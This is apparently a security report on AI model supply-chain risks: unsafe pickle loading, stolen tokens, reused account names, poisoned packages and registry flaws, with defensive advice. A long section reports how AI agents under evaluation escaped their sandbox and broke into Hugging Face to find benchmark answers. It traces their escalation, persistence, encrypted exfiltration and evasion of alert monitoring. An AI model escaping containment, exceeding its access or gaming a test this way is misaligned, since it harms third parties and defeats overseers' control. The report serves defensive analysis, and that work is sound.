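In October 2026, Nguyen, Le and Babar of Adelaide University looked at what happens after a scanner flags a model (*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*). They began with Insights DB, a public database run by Protect AI, which sells model scanning. In January 2026 the database listed 16,977 Hugging Face models with possible threats. A flag means the scanner found something that could run code or otherwise cause harm, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted an attack.

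The researchers searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face Spaces for the models' exact names. They also followed the labels publishers use to declare that one model derives from another.

| Where the models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub projects that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
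| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |
| As the base of other models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |

These figures show wide use, but not every mention is a risk. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 mentions, is one that Hugging Face made for testing software. Excluding test files and languages other than Python left 1,156 files from 817 repositories for closer analysis. The search misses private code and names that a program assembles as it runs, so actual use could be higher.

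Apart from test models, the most used model is distilbert-student, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. Insights DB flags it for possible code execution through pickle. It appears in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces, and other people have fine-tuned it into 24 more models. Only four of those use safetensors, and the other 20 still use the older file format.

A hidden function call doesn't normally pass from a base model to a model fine-tuned from it, although Nguyen and colleagues describe vulnerability as spreading through fine-tuning. The call runs when somebody loads the base model, and the library then writes a new file from the objects in memory. The new file won't contain the call unless the hostile code interferes with the saving. The habit of using pickle does carry over, as do any Python files that the new model still needs.

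Inheritance seems to explain few of the study's flags. Of the 419 derived models, 43 were also flagged, and only 57 of the 3,765 flagged models with a declared parent had a flagged parent. Some parents or derived models may not have been scanned. Fine-tuning is still dangerous for the person who does it, because their machine loads the base model and may also hold the training data.

The researchers also examined how programmers load flagged models. They found 554 places where the type of threat matched the type of loader, and judged 553 of them unsafe. In 48 places the code explicitly allowed a repository's Python files to run. None of the recurring code patterns checked where the model came from or whether somebody had altered it.

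The figure of 553 is probably too high for people with current software. It includes code that loads a PyTorch file without specifying `weights_only`, although PyTorch has restricted such loading by default since version 2.6. It also includes 16 uses of Keras that don't specify `safe_mode`, which is on by default. Projects that still run old versions lack these protections, and the study doesn't report how many such projects there are.

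### What safetensors and weights-only loading remove

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and file position of each block of weights, and the weights themselves come after it. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure and cite independent audits.

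Safetensors protects only the file that uses it. A repository may contain the same model in both safetensors and pickle formats, and a program that loads the pickle file is not protected. Programmers can set Transformers to load only safetensors weights. They also need to leave `trust_remote_code` off, because safetensors does not stop Python files stored next to the weights from running.

Weights-only loading makes old pickle files safer to load without converting them. PyTorch reads the file's instructions with a restricted interpreter that can call only functions on a short approved list. If the file names any other function, loading stops with an error. In the earlier example, the interpreter would not import `print`, so no greeting would appear.

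Weights-only loading rejects some harmless models because they use functions that are not on its approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format and found that 219 of them (15.4 per cent) had at least one model that weights-only loading would reject. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Many of the rejected functions come from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

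Library developers sometimes respond by turning the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, did so because its models need functions that aren't on the list. Somebody who loads a Flair model with the latest PyTorch may believe the default protects them when it doesn't. A user can instead approve extra functions one at a time, but has to judge whether each is safe. Kellas and colleagues' system, PickleBall, works out a separate list for each library from its source code.

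The loaders can also have flaws. PyTorch's developers disclosed in April 2025 that versions up to 2.5.1 could run an attacker's code even with weights-only loading switched on. Version 2.6 fixes this flaw, CVE-2025-32434. A later flaw in the same loader, CVE-2026-24747, allowed a crafted file to corrupt memory, and version 2.10 fixes it. The software that reads safetensors files is much simpler, which leaves less room for such mistakes, but it can still contain them.

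Neither measure checks what the weights do. Somebody can train a model with a backdoor, so that it behaves normally unless its input contains a certain word or pattern. The insurance company's letter-sorting model could sort other letters correctly but send any letter containing a particular phrase to the wrong department. The loader would accept the file because all its numbers would be valid, and the team would discover the problem only if a test letter happened to contain the phrase.

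## How a trusted repository, package or registry entry is replaced

A team may examine a model before using it and still load something different a month later. Code usually refers to a model by name, which on Hugging Face consists of the publisher's account and a title. Unless the code also asks for a particular version, the library fetches the newest files under that name. The makers of the fake Privacy Filter had to persuade people to pick a new model, but an attacker who can change the files under an existing name can reach teams whose notebooks already load it, and those notebooks keep working.

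Attackers can take control of a trusted name by stealing the publisher's token, registering an account name the publisher has given up, or taking over an automated service that edits other people's repositories. They can also alter a package the notebook installs, without changing the model.

### Stolen publishing tokens

People sometimes leave Hugging Face tokens in public code, including tokens that allow publishing. In November 2023 Lasso Security, which sells protection for applications built on language models, searched GitHub and Hugging Face for exposed tokens. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) reports that 1,681 of them still worked and gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of these working tokens, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could change an organisation's repositories.

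The tokens let Lasso write to the accounts behind Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, language models with millions of downloads. To prove it, Lanyado created a repository called "test" in Meta's account. The tokens also allowed changes to 14 popular datasets, so an attacker could have altered training data as well as models.

Lanyado changed no existing model and doesn't report that anyone else had. Lanyado also doesn't say how long the tokens had been public. Meta, Google, Microsoft and many others revoked their tokens on the day Lasso told them. Lanyado urged Hugging Face to scan for exposed tokens and revoke them itself.

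Tokens can also leak from the hub. The owner of a Space can store keys as "secrets", which Hugging Face passes to the running application. In May 2024 the company detected an intruder in the Spaces platform. Its *Space secrets leak disclosure* says the company suspected unauthorised access to some secrets. It does not give the number of users or applications affected, and contains no evidence that anyone used a stolen secret to replace a model.

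Hugging Face revoked the tokens it found among those secrets and improved its system for detecting leaked tokens. It also removed tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, which had made it hard to trace who did what. New tokens are now fine-grained by default, so the owner chooses what each one can do. If the insurance team's notebook holds a token that can only read one model, a thief can't use it to publish anything.

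### Account names that somebody else can register

When a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, the account name becomes available again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, 2025) describes how an attacker can register that name, create a model with the same name as the original, and wait for programs that still request it.

After an ordinary deletion, programs that still request the old name first receive a "not found" error, which gives their owners a chance to notice. A change of ownership is more dangerous because users never see an error. When a company buys a smaller one and moves the smaller company's models to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so existing code keeps working. If the buyer then deletes the old account, the redirects still work until an attacker registers that account's name. After that, the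 old model name leads to the attacker's model.

Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI listed Hugging Face models that Google had verified as ready to deploy, but the publishers of several had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they got into the container that ran it, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they gained the permissions of the machine serving the model. They removed the hostile code after each test.

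The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that referred to models whose publisher's name anyone could register. They give no exact count and report no criminal use of the method.

Since Saraf and Balassiano's report in February 2025, Google has scanned its list every day for models without a publisher and blocked their deployment. An attacker who registered a name within hours of its deletion might get past a scan that looks only for missing accounts. In September 2025 the researchers wrote that the risk remained for anyone who loads models by name alone.

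### A conversion service that edited other people's repositories

Hugging Face set up a service to help publishers move from pickle to safetensors. A visitor could enter the name of any public repository, whether or not they owned it. The service loaded the PyTorch file, saved the weights as safetensors, and used an official account called SFconvertbot to open a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject.

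Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service opened pickle files with a loader that ran any code inside them. In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed how an attacker could use this. The company's researchers uploaded a model with hidden code and asked the service to convert it. The service normally rejected a conversion if the new file's size differed from the old one's by more than 1 per cent, but the hidden code ran before this check and disabled it. The code then contacted a server outside Hugging Face, which proved that an attacker could send data out.

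The bot's token was in the same environment. An attacker could have used it to propose changes to any repository on the site under the name of a service that owners trusted. The researchers also built their own Space to resemble the converter and showed that altered code stayed in memory after a visitor reloaded the page. An attacker could therefore have tampered with every model that later users submitted. Using safetensors would not have protected those users from altered weights.

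The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then. Google and Microsoft, which together had 905 models on the site, had accepted its changes to some of their repositories. The owners of one Google image model with 3.8 million downloads a month had accepted the bot's proposal but rejected another that edited the description. These figures don't show that anyone abused this trust. HiddenLayer did not take the token and found no sign of tampering in the Google model. An attacker with the token would still have needed each owner to accept the change.

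Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (March 2023), a review of the safetensors library, had already reported code execution in the conversion tool. People who ran the tool from the command line had to dismiss a warning first. That warning may be enough protection on a user's own machine, but the hosted version opened strangers' files in an environment that also held a token that could propose changes across the site.

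HiddenLayer told Hugging Face before publishing, but doesn't report what Hugging Face changed. A safer design would convert each file in a fresh container without a token or internet access, and use a separate program that never opens the original file to submit the pull request.

### Poisoned packages

Notebooks also install packages, mostly from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish. Many notebooks begin with a cell that lists package names without version numbers, so a new machine installs the newest versions available that day.

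In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call many companies' language models through one interface. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run automatically during software builds. According to Akamai, a security company, a group called TeamPCP used a stolen token on 19 March to attach malicious code to 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub component. Builds that used one of those tags then ran the attackers' code, even though the version they requested had not changed. The code could read the secrets in the build system, and LiteLLM's publishing token leaked this way.

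The malicious LiteLLM versions collected credentials and files during installation and sent them to the attackers. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes and quarantined the versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload. It counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time. Willison (2026) relayed an earlier count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes in *LiteLLM Hack*. PyPI's figures are more reliable because it runs the site and carried out the quarantine. Neither count measures the number of victims, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day. PyPI does not report how many credentials were stolen.

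PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations were taking the newest version automatically. The estimate is rough because it compares downloads during the attack with the weekly average. Users may also have received LiteLLM as a dependency of another package. Willison cites a count of 2,337 packages that depended on it, 88 per cent of which allowed the compromised versions.

The quick discovery was partly luck. A mistake in the malware made it keep starting copies of itself until the machine failed, and Trend Micro, another security vendor, believes nobody would have noticed it otherwise.

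A month later, on 30 April, attackers published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library for organising training code. The developers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), describes code that appeared to collect credentials. The developers advise anyone who installed version 2.6.2 or 2.6.3 to replace their credentials, rebuild the machine and go back to 2.6.1. In *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*, Sonatype, which sells package scanning, blames a compromised publisher account and says the malware also published infected packages. The developers were still investigating the cause when they last updated their advisory on 12 May.

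Attackers had compromised popular machine-learning packages before. In December 2024 they added a cryptocurrency miner to releases of Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, and PyPI published an analysis of the attack. The 2026 malware was more dangerous to other projects because it stole credentials. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers steal publishing tokens from developers' machines and use them to compromise the next package.

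LiteLLM's developers have since adopted Trusted Publishing, in which the build system gets a token that soon expires instead of storing a permanent one. The Trivy attackers stole their token three weeks before they used it, by which time a short-lived token would have expired. Trusted Publishing protects less against someone who controls the build system and can request a new token, so PyPI recommends that a person approve each release.

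Users can protect themselves with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same hash. The installer refuses a package whose hash doesn't match. A list of versions alone is weaker because it doesn't identify the files.

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions. Security updates need an exemption, because a cooldown would also delay urgent fixes, and attackers reached Sysdig's Marimo decoys within ten hours of the advisory. Cooldowns work only if somebody else finds the malware during the wait. Security researchers scan new packages, but the LiteLLM attack was discovered because a machine crashed after installing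 the package.

### Swapping a model inside a team's registry

Models can also change after they reach the team's own registry. Many teams use MLflow, an open-source system for recording experiments and storing models. When the insurance team's letter-sorting model passes its tests, someone labels that version "production". The production server fetches whichever version has that label, so the team can release a new version without editing the server's code.

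Anyone who can write to the registry can add a new version and move an existing label to it, which leaves a visible change in the registry. If they can overwrite the stored files of the existing version, they can replace its contents without changing the label or version number.

NVD's *CVE-2026-2651 Detail* (2026), published on 25 May, describes a flaw in MLflow that let attackers replace stored models. An MLflow server can store model files itself and accept large ones in several parts. The endpoints that received the parts didn't check whether the user had permission to change those files. For example, an attacker with a junior analyst's account could overwrite a letter-sorting model, and the attacker's code could then run on the production server the next time it loaded the model.

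OSV's *Missing Authorization Validation in mlflow/mlflow* lists a severity of 9.0 and an attack that requires only a low-privilege account and some action by another user. NVD's version numbers are contradictory, listing a development version of 3.10.1 as affected but 3.10.0 as fixed. Snyk's *Missing Authorization Affecting mlflow package, versions [,3.10.0)* (2026) lists all versions before 3.10.0 as affected. Snyk, which sells tools for checking packages, records a proof of concept but no attacks.

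Anyone with write access to a stored MLflow model can run code on every machine that loads it, even if the weights are in a safe format. An MLflow model comes with a settings file that can name a Python module for loading it. According to HiddenLayer's *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (8 September 2026), MLflow imports that module from the model's own folder and so runs whatever code is there. HiddenLayer lists this as a flaw, CVE-2026-79721, in every version since the first.

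GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mlflow package* lists two more missing permission checks from 2026. One let any logged-in user add dataset records to another user's experiment, although MLflow refused the same user's attempt to add a measurement. The other let a user who lacked permission to read another user's files create a model version that pointed to them. As with Marimo's terminal, the developers had protected some endpoints and missed others.

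An attacker may also swap the model on its way into a registry. Google's software for uploading models to Vertex AI first copied them to a storage bucket, whose default name it built from the customer's project name and region. Hadad (2026), in *Pickle in the Middle*, found that the software checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it. Because bucket names are unique across Google's cloud, an attacker could create the bucket first, in their own project, and receive the customer's upload.

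Vertex AI collected the model file about 2.5 seconds after the upload. Hadad, of Unit 42, wrote a program that reacted to the upload in about 0.8 seconds and replaced the model before Vertex AI read it. The attack worked only if the customer had never used the default bucket in that region and hadn't chosen another bucket. Hadad tested versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the software, and Google completed the fix in 1.148.0 on 15 April 2026.

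### Loading "latest" or a fixed revision

Suppose the insurance team downloads its base model on 2 March, tests it and finds nothing wrong. It writes down the revision, the identifier that Git gives to one exact state of a repository, and the hash of the weights file. On 4 May somebody replaces the model. On 6 May a colleague reruns the training notebook on a new machine. The result depends on the attacker's method and on what the notebook asks for:

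| What happened on 4 May | The notebook asks for "latest" | The notebook asks for the 2 March revision |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker published with a stolen token | Loads the attacker's model | Loads the original |
| An attacker registered the publisher's deleted name | Loads the attacker's model | Stops with an error, or loads the original |
| The publisher accepted a bad file from a conversion bot | Loads the bad file | Loads the original |
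| An attacker poisoned a package that the notebook installs | Runs the package's code | Runs the package's code |

Git computes a revision's identifier from the repository's contents and history, so an attacker can't give new files the old identifier. An attacker who registers a deleted name starts with an empty repository, so the notebook's request for the 2 March revision fails. If the attacker uploads a copy of the old repository to avoid the error, the notebook gets the original files.

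Pinning a model to a revision does not pin its packages, which need their own lock file. A version tag cannot replace a revision because the tag's owner can move it to different code, as the attackers did with Trivy's.

The hash lets the team check any copy of the file, including one in its own storage. Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping such a copy for sensitive systems. The team can also keep using that copy if the publisher deletes the model. The notebook has to compare the hashes before loading the file, since a pickle file can run code as it loads.

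Requesting version 7 from a registry instead of the label "production" protects the team if an attacker moves the label, but not if the attacker overwrites version 7's files, as the MLflow flaw allowed. To detect that, the production server would need to check the files against a hash that the team recorded when it approved the model. The hash must be stored outside the registry, where someone with write access to the registry can't change it, and must also cover the settings and Python files. For the Vertex AI attack, the team would have had to compute the hash before the upload, because the registry never received the genuine file.

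With a fixed revision, the team also stops receiving improvements and security fixes automatically. Someone has to decide when to move to a new revision and examine that revision first, or the team takes the same risk as with "latest", only less often.

None of this helps if the model was already infected on 2 March. The team would have recorded the hash of an infected file, and every later check would pass because the file hadn't changed. Signatures and provenance records can help establish who published that first version, but not whether it is harmless. A fixed revision may even prolong the infection. If the publisher discovers the problem in April and uploads a clean model, a notebook set to load "latest" will get it, while the insurance team will keep loading the infected one until somebody reads the warning and changes the revision.

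## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

A team that pins its models to fixed revisions still relies on the model hub to keep those revisions intact. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator rights on some of its internal systems. It is the best-documented compromise of a model hub because both companies published their findings.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from one of its model evaluations. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a technical timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI published a report based on its own records on 26 August.

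The evidence that OpenAI was responsible is strong. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up, and its investigators had separately found the name of an OpenAI server.

### The agents' aim and the scale of the attack

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, an academic benchmark that requires models to exploit real software flaws. It had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped their isolated test environment through an unknown flaw in the server that supplied them with software packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions. Both companies conclude that the agents broke in to cheat on the test. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased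 research model, which carried out most of the attack.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters of related actions (which have nothing to do with the computer clusters described below). The first took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day:

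| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a way to send commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Taking over machines and clusters at Hugging Face |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

Hugging Face later corrected its description of the attack's length, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents spent only about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face.

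Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so the total reflects the agents' persistence more than the damage. Only 56 actions sent data out. The total is a minimum because Hugging Face could count only what it recovered.

### A dataset that returned the worker's own files

On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the hub, and it shared the credentials with other agents. Hugging Face had improved its detection of leaked tokens after the 2024 leak from Spaces, but these tokens still worked. In May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI training run had used six other exposed tokens to create a repository and run a small relay program in a Space. Revoking exposed tokens faster probably wouldn't have prevented the July attack, because anyone can open an account and upload a dataset, but it would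 have made the attack less convenient.

An attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone to download a dataset, because Hugging Face's own workers open uploaded files automatically to prepare previews.

The agents' first successful attack used HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets. An HDF5 file can store its data in a separate file and record only that file's location. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that pointed to files on the worker. The worker read them as data and returned their contents through the public preview. One file contained the settings of the worker's running process, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Others contained the worker's source code, which the agents could study for more flaws.

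In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale describes an earlier attempt to make the worker contact the cloud's metadata service. The loading software blocked the request because the address did not belong to Hugging Face. This check covered only web addresses, not files on the worker's own disk, and the loader had no rule preventing a dataset from referring to files outside it. Hatagale, whose company SecureLayer7 sells penetration testing, recommends keeping long-lived secrets out of a process's environment, where any flaw that lets an attacker read files can expose them.

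On 16 July, Hugging Face initially described this flaw as one of two ways of running code, calling it a "remote-code dataset loader". In the timeline of 27 July, the flaw only disclosed files, and the agents needed the other flaw to run code. Elastic, which sells detection software, describes the same change.

The correction matters to operators of similar services because the original wording suggests a dataset script of the kind the Datasets library stopped supporting in 2025. Operators who had disabled such scripts might have thought they were safe, but this dataset could steal credentials without running any code of its own.

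OpenAI's August report describes another leak through HDF5, in which a different kind of crafted file made a worker return a small piece of its memory alongside the data it was supposed to read.

### A template that ran code

The second flaw was in how the loader read descriptions of where a dataset's pieces are stored. These descriptions can contain templates, which are placeholders for a program to fill in. The loader filled them in with Jinja2, a tool that programmers often use to build web pages. Expressions in Jinja2 templates can reach ordinary Python functions unless the program restricts them. An agent put a template in a field that should have held a number, and the worker ran the code in it.

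The loader should have accepted only a number in that field. The worker also needed stronger isolation, so that a stranger's code could do little harm if it ran there anyway. Isolation is the more important fix because it also limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

The agents used this flaw to install a small control program on the workers. Every five seconds, the program fetched a file of commands from a public Hugging Face dataset, ran any new ones and uploaded the results to the same dataset. According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 workers.

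The agents also sent messages through public text-sharing sites and a service that records web requests. Blocking all outbound traffic except to approved destinations, as Hatagale recommends, would have closed those channels, but allowing all traffic to Hugging Face would have left the dataset channel open. Workers need access to Hugging Face, so the operator would also have to restrict which repositories they can read from and write to.

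### From one worker to the clusters

Hugging Face runs its workers on Kubernetes, which places containers in pods and runs the pods on machines called nodes. A cluster is a group of nodes managed together. Each worker was a pod, and its code should not have been able to control the node it ran on.

The pods could contact the cloud's metadata service and obtain the identity of the node they ran on. The agents used that identity to log in to the cluster. Wiz had used the same route in its 2024 test of another Hugging Face service and recommended blocking it. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked it for every pod in the cluster only after the July intrusion.

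With the node's identity, one agent could read information about a single node and its pod, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets. The agents gained more access through the account of a storage driver, a program that connects disks to pods. This account could create pods anywhere in the cluster, which a storage driver does not need to do. Kubernetes can check each new pod against admission rules before starting it, but Hugging Face had no rule against pods that request full access to their node.

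At 19:53 UTC on 11 July, the agents created such a pod and became root on its node. They then took control of eleven nodes through pods that restarted automatically, so deleting the pods would not have removed the agents. OpenAI describes another route to root, through a privileged program that was already running. Many agents were working at once, so both accounts may be correct. An admission rule would have blocked the first route but perhaps not the second.

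The agents then read a stored secret that contained 136 keys. One belonged to an access broker, a service that manages connections to Hugging Face's clusters. The company had given the broker one credential for several clusters and, by mistake, put it in a group whose members have unlimited rights. Hatagale reports that the agents used it to become administrators of two clusters within one second. If each cluster had had a separate, limited credential, this theft would not have given the agents access to all of them.

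OpenAI gives a narrower account of the result, confirming administrator-level access to one connected cluster and the creation of a privileged pod in another. By either account, the agents went from one worker to controlling several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure in about 13 hours.

### Internal services and source code

The agents also stole a key to Hugging Face's virtual private network, which connects the company's internal machines. They used it to add a compromised node to the network at 21:23 UTC on 11 July, and later a machine outside the company. The network accepted both because they had a valid key, and did not check whether they belonged there. In their summaries of the same timeline, noze writes that the agents reached 181 devices this way, while Hatagale writes that they joined the network 181 times, which would not mean that they reached that many devices.

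The agents also stole the private key that signs identity tokens, which let them make new valid tokens whenever they needed them. OpenAI reports that the agents used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

Hatagale recommends keeping signing keys in hardware or a cloud service that signs tokens but never releases the key. An intruder could still request signatures while inside the company's systems, but could not copy the key and keep making tokens elsewhere.

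Hugging Face's source code was exposed through a GitHub App, an automated account that could write to repositories and open pull requests. On 13 July the agents changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request. This started the build system's automatic tests, which ran the agents' code and contacted an outside address. Nobody merged the change or released software containing it. Requiring a person to approve the change before the tests ran would also have kept the agents' code out of the build system.

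Dubach reports that other Hugging Face controls blocked 84 operations on stores of credentials and cluster keys. The agents also sent destructive cloud commands in a trial mode that checks a command without carrying it out. Hatagale interprets this as deliberate restraint, but trial runs can also show an intruder which permissions it has. According to Hatagale, access controls blocked every real change the agents attempted in the cloud.

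Hugging Face's conclusion that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" has better support than Willison's (2026) conclusion that the best models, without guardrails, "will find an exploit if there is one to be found". Once inside, the agents relied mostly on exposed keys and excessive permissions. A skilled person could have used the same weaknesses, but would have taken much longer to try so many routes. The evidence doesn't establish Willison's conclusion because it can't show how many flaws the agents missed.

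### Why the response was late

The agents entered Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on Monday.

Hugging Face's monitoring produced signals during the attack. The company uses a language model to pick out the security alerts that need attention, and its disclosure says that connecting several signals revealed the compromise. According to noze, the system never connected the signals while the attack was under way. Hatagale writes that the system did connect them but did not rate the result as serious enough to page the on-call staff.

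Hatagale's version, in which the weekend delay came from how Hugging Face graded and delivered the alert, is more likely. It agrees with Hugging Face's disclosure, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That change alone would help little if the system had failed to recognise the attack.

The delay gave the agents time to collect more credentials. If somebody had isolated the workers on Saturday before the agents became root on a node, Hugging Face would probably have had far fewer machines to rebuild and keys to replace.

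Monitoring also missed much of the content the agents sent out. They split, compressed and encrypted the stolen data, so a simple text search of the logs did not reveal most of the secrets. Much of their traffic went to well-known public services, which would not trigger an alarm based on a site's reputation.

OpenAI took even longer to connect its agents with the attack. The alert that led it to investigate came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had stopped the agents, and concerned their activity on OpenAI's own systems.

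### Reading the logs with an open-weight model

Before entering Hugging Face's systems, the agents took over someone else's code-testing server on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that server, which gave its investigators an unusually good source. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation of how it matched the commands in those logs with its own records of the workers.

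The logs contained more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face first tried to analyse them with commercial language models. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safety filters blocked because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Both noze and Hatagale identify the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house. The model helped investigators reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity.

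It also worked out how the agents had encrypted their data, using a key they had left in their own logs. A text search had found only about a quarter of the secrets the investigators eventually recovered. Finding the rest mattered for the clean-up because a company that doesn't know which credentials were stolen has to replace every one the intruder might have reached.

Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days, but it has a commercial interest in open-weight models because it hosts them. Its advice to prepare a self-hosted model before an incident is sound even if the model saved less time than the company estimates. Investigators still have to compare the model's findings with the original records because a language model can misread a log.

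Some outside evidence supports the reconstruction. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat-intelligence company describes cataloguing 544 objects from two public repositories used by the agents and retrieving 510 of them, including attack tools, command output and stolen files. The agents uploaded the objects over about eight and a half hours from 17:01 UTC on 11 July, while they were expanding their access. Most of the rest of the reconstruction relies on public accounts from Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the company responsible. These accounts agree on the main steps, but both companies have reputations to protect.

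### Repairs

Hugging Face closed both routes into the dataset workers and rebuilt the compromised nodes. It replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the admission rules on its clusters, reported the attack to the police, and advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

Fixing the loader removes only the flaws that the agents used. The workers still have to use complex software to open files from strangers, so somebody may find another way to run code on the workers. The stricter admission rules and the block on the metadata service would still help then, because they make it harder for an intruder to get from a worker to the node and the rest of the cluster.

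### What Hugging Face found about tampering

Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it had "found no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces". It also said it had checked its software supply chain, which it defined as container images and published packages, and found it clean.

The second finding rests on a direct test in which, according to noze, the hashes of the images and packages matched the expected ones. A match shows that the file is the one the company meant to publish, if the intruders could not alter the list of expected hashes. Checking that the source code was harmless before the company built the file requires a separate code review.

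The statement about models, datasets and Spaces means that investigators looked for changes and found none. A repository's change history would probably reveal an ordinary replacement made with a stolen company credential, but a change made with a user's own leaked token is harder to recognise because the history attributes it to that user. The agents had 14 users' credentials and could forge other tokens, so the search cannot rule out changes of this kind.

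The agents' behaviour makes hidden tampering unlikely. They were looking for benchmark solutions and had no apparent reason to infect other people's models. They wrote to public dataset repositories, but in the known cases they did so to pass commands and store stolen data. This supports Hugging Face's finding but doesn't prove that every file on the hub is unchanged.

Dubach writes that no unauthorised change reached the software that Hugging Face released, and both companies' accounts support this. According to noze, whose claim is broader, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. This can't be literally true of the whole intrusion if, as OpenAI later reported, the agents changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request.

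Although the supply chain was clean, Hugging Face identified five customer datasets that the agents had accessed, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or an older benchmark called CyberGym. The agents also read records of searches on the dataset server. Network records showed no bulk copying from the server's internal database, but such records mainly show how much data moved, so they can't rule out that a few entries were copied.

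In August OpenAI added that its agents had downloaded four private Hugging Face code repositories. They also copied rows from private datasets and a 16-megabyte CyberGym archive, which they encrypted and uploaded in five parts to a public dataset. The archive and the 731-megabyte file, which also came from CyberGym, may belong to the five datasets that Hugging Face had already identified. Anyone who obtained a copy of the stolen source code could search it for new flaws.

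Users who recorded a model's hash before 11 July, as the insurance team did in March, can check the model against that hash themselves. Teams with no hash or copy from before that date have to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

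## Checking components before they enter a project

A recorded hash shows whether a model has changed since the team first downloaded it, but not whether that first download was safe. The team has to check its safety before anyone loads the file. One way is to set up an admission process, in which every outside component goes through the same checks, and notebooks and production servers load only components that pass.

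### From a request to the internal registry

Suppose the insurance team wants a newer base model for its letter sorter. An analyst submits a request listing the repository, the exact revision, the files needed and their purpose. A reviewer can reject some models without downloading anything. The reviewer might find that the account name imitates a well-known publisher's, that the instructions include running a set-up script, as the fake Privacy Filter's did, or that the weights are available only as pickle when a similar model is available as safetensors.

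Refusing pickle-based models probably rules out fewer models than it once did. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found such models in 9.3 per cent of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Kellas and colleagues put the figure at about 45 per cent for March 2025, but they also counted older repositories, some of which keep a pickle copy alongside one in a safer format.

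If the request passes, an automated account downloads the files into quarantine, a storage area that no notebook or production server can read. The account lists the files and computes their hashes but opens none of them. This step can reject an incomplete download, an unexpected program file, or weights that are far too small, like the 10-kilobyte file that was supposed to be a Qwen2 model. The reviewer may also hold recent uploads in case somebody else finds a problem. The hold has to be long, since the false Qwen2 model had been public for three days when Ali and Case detected it.

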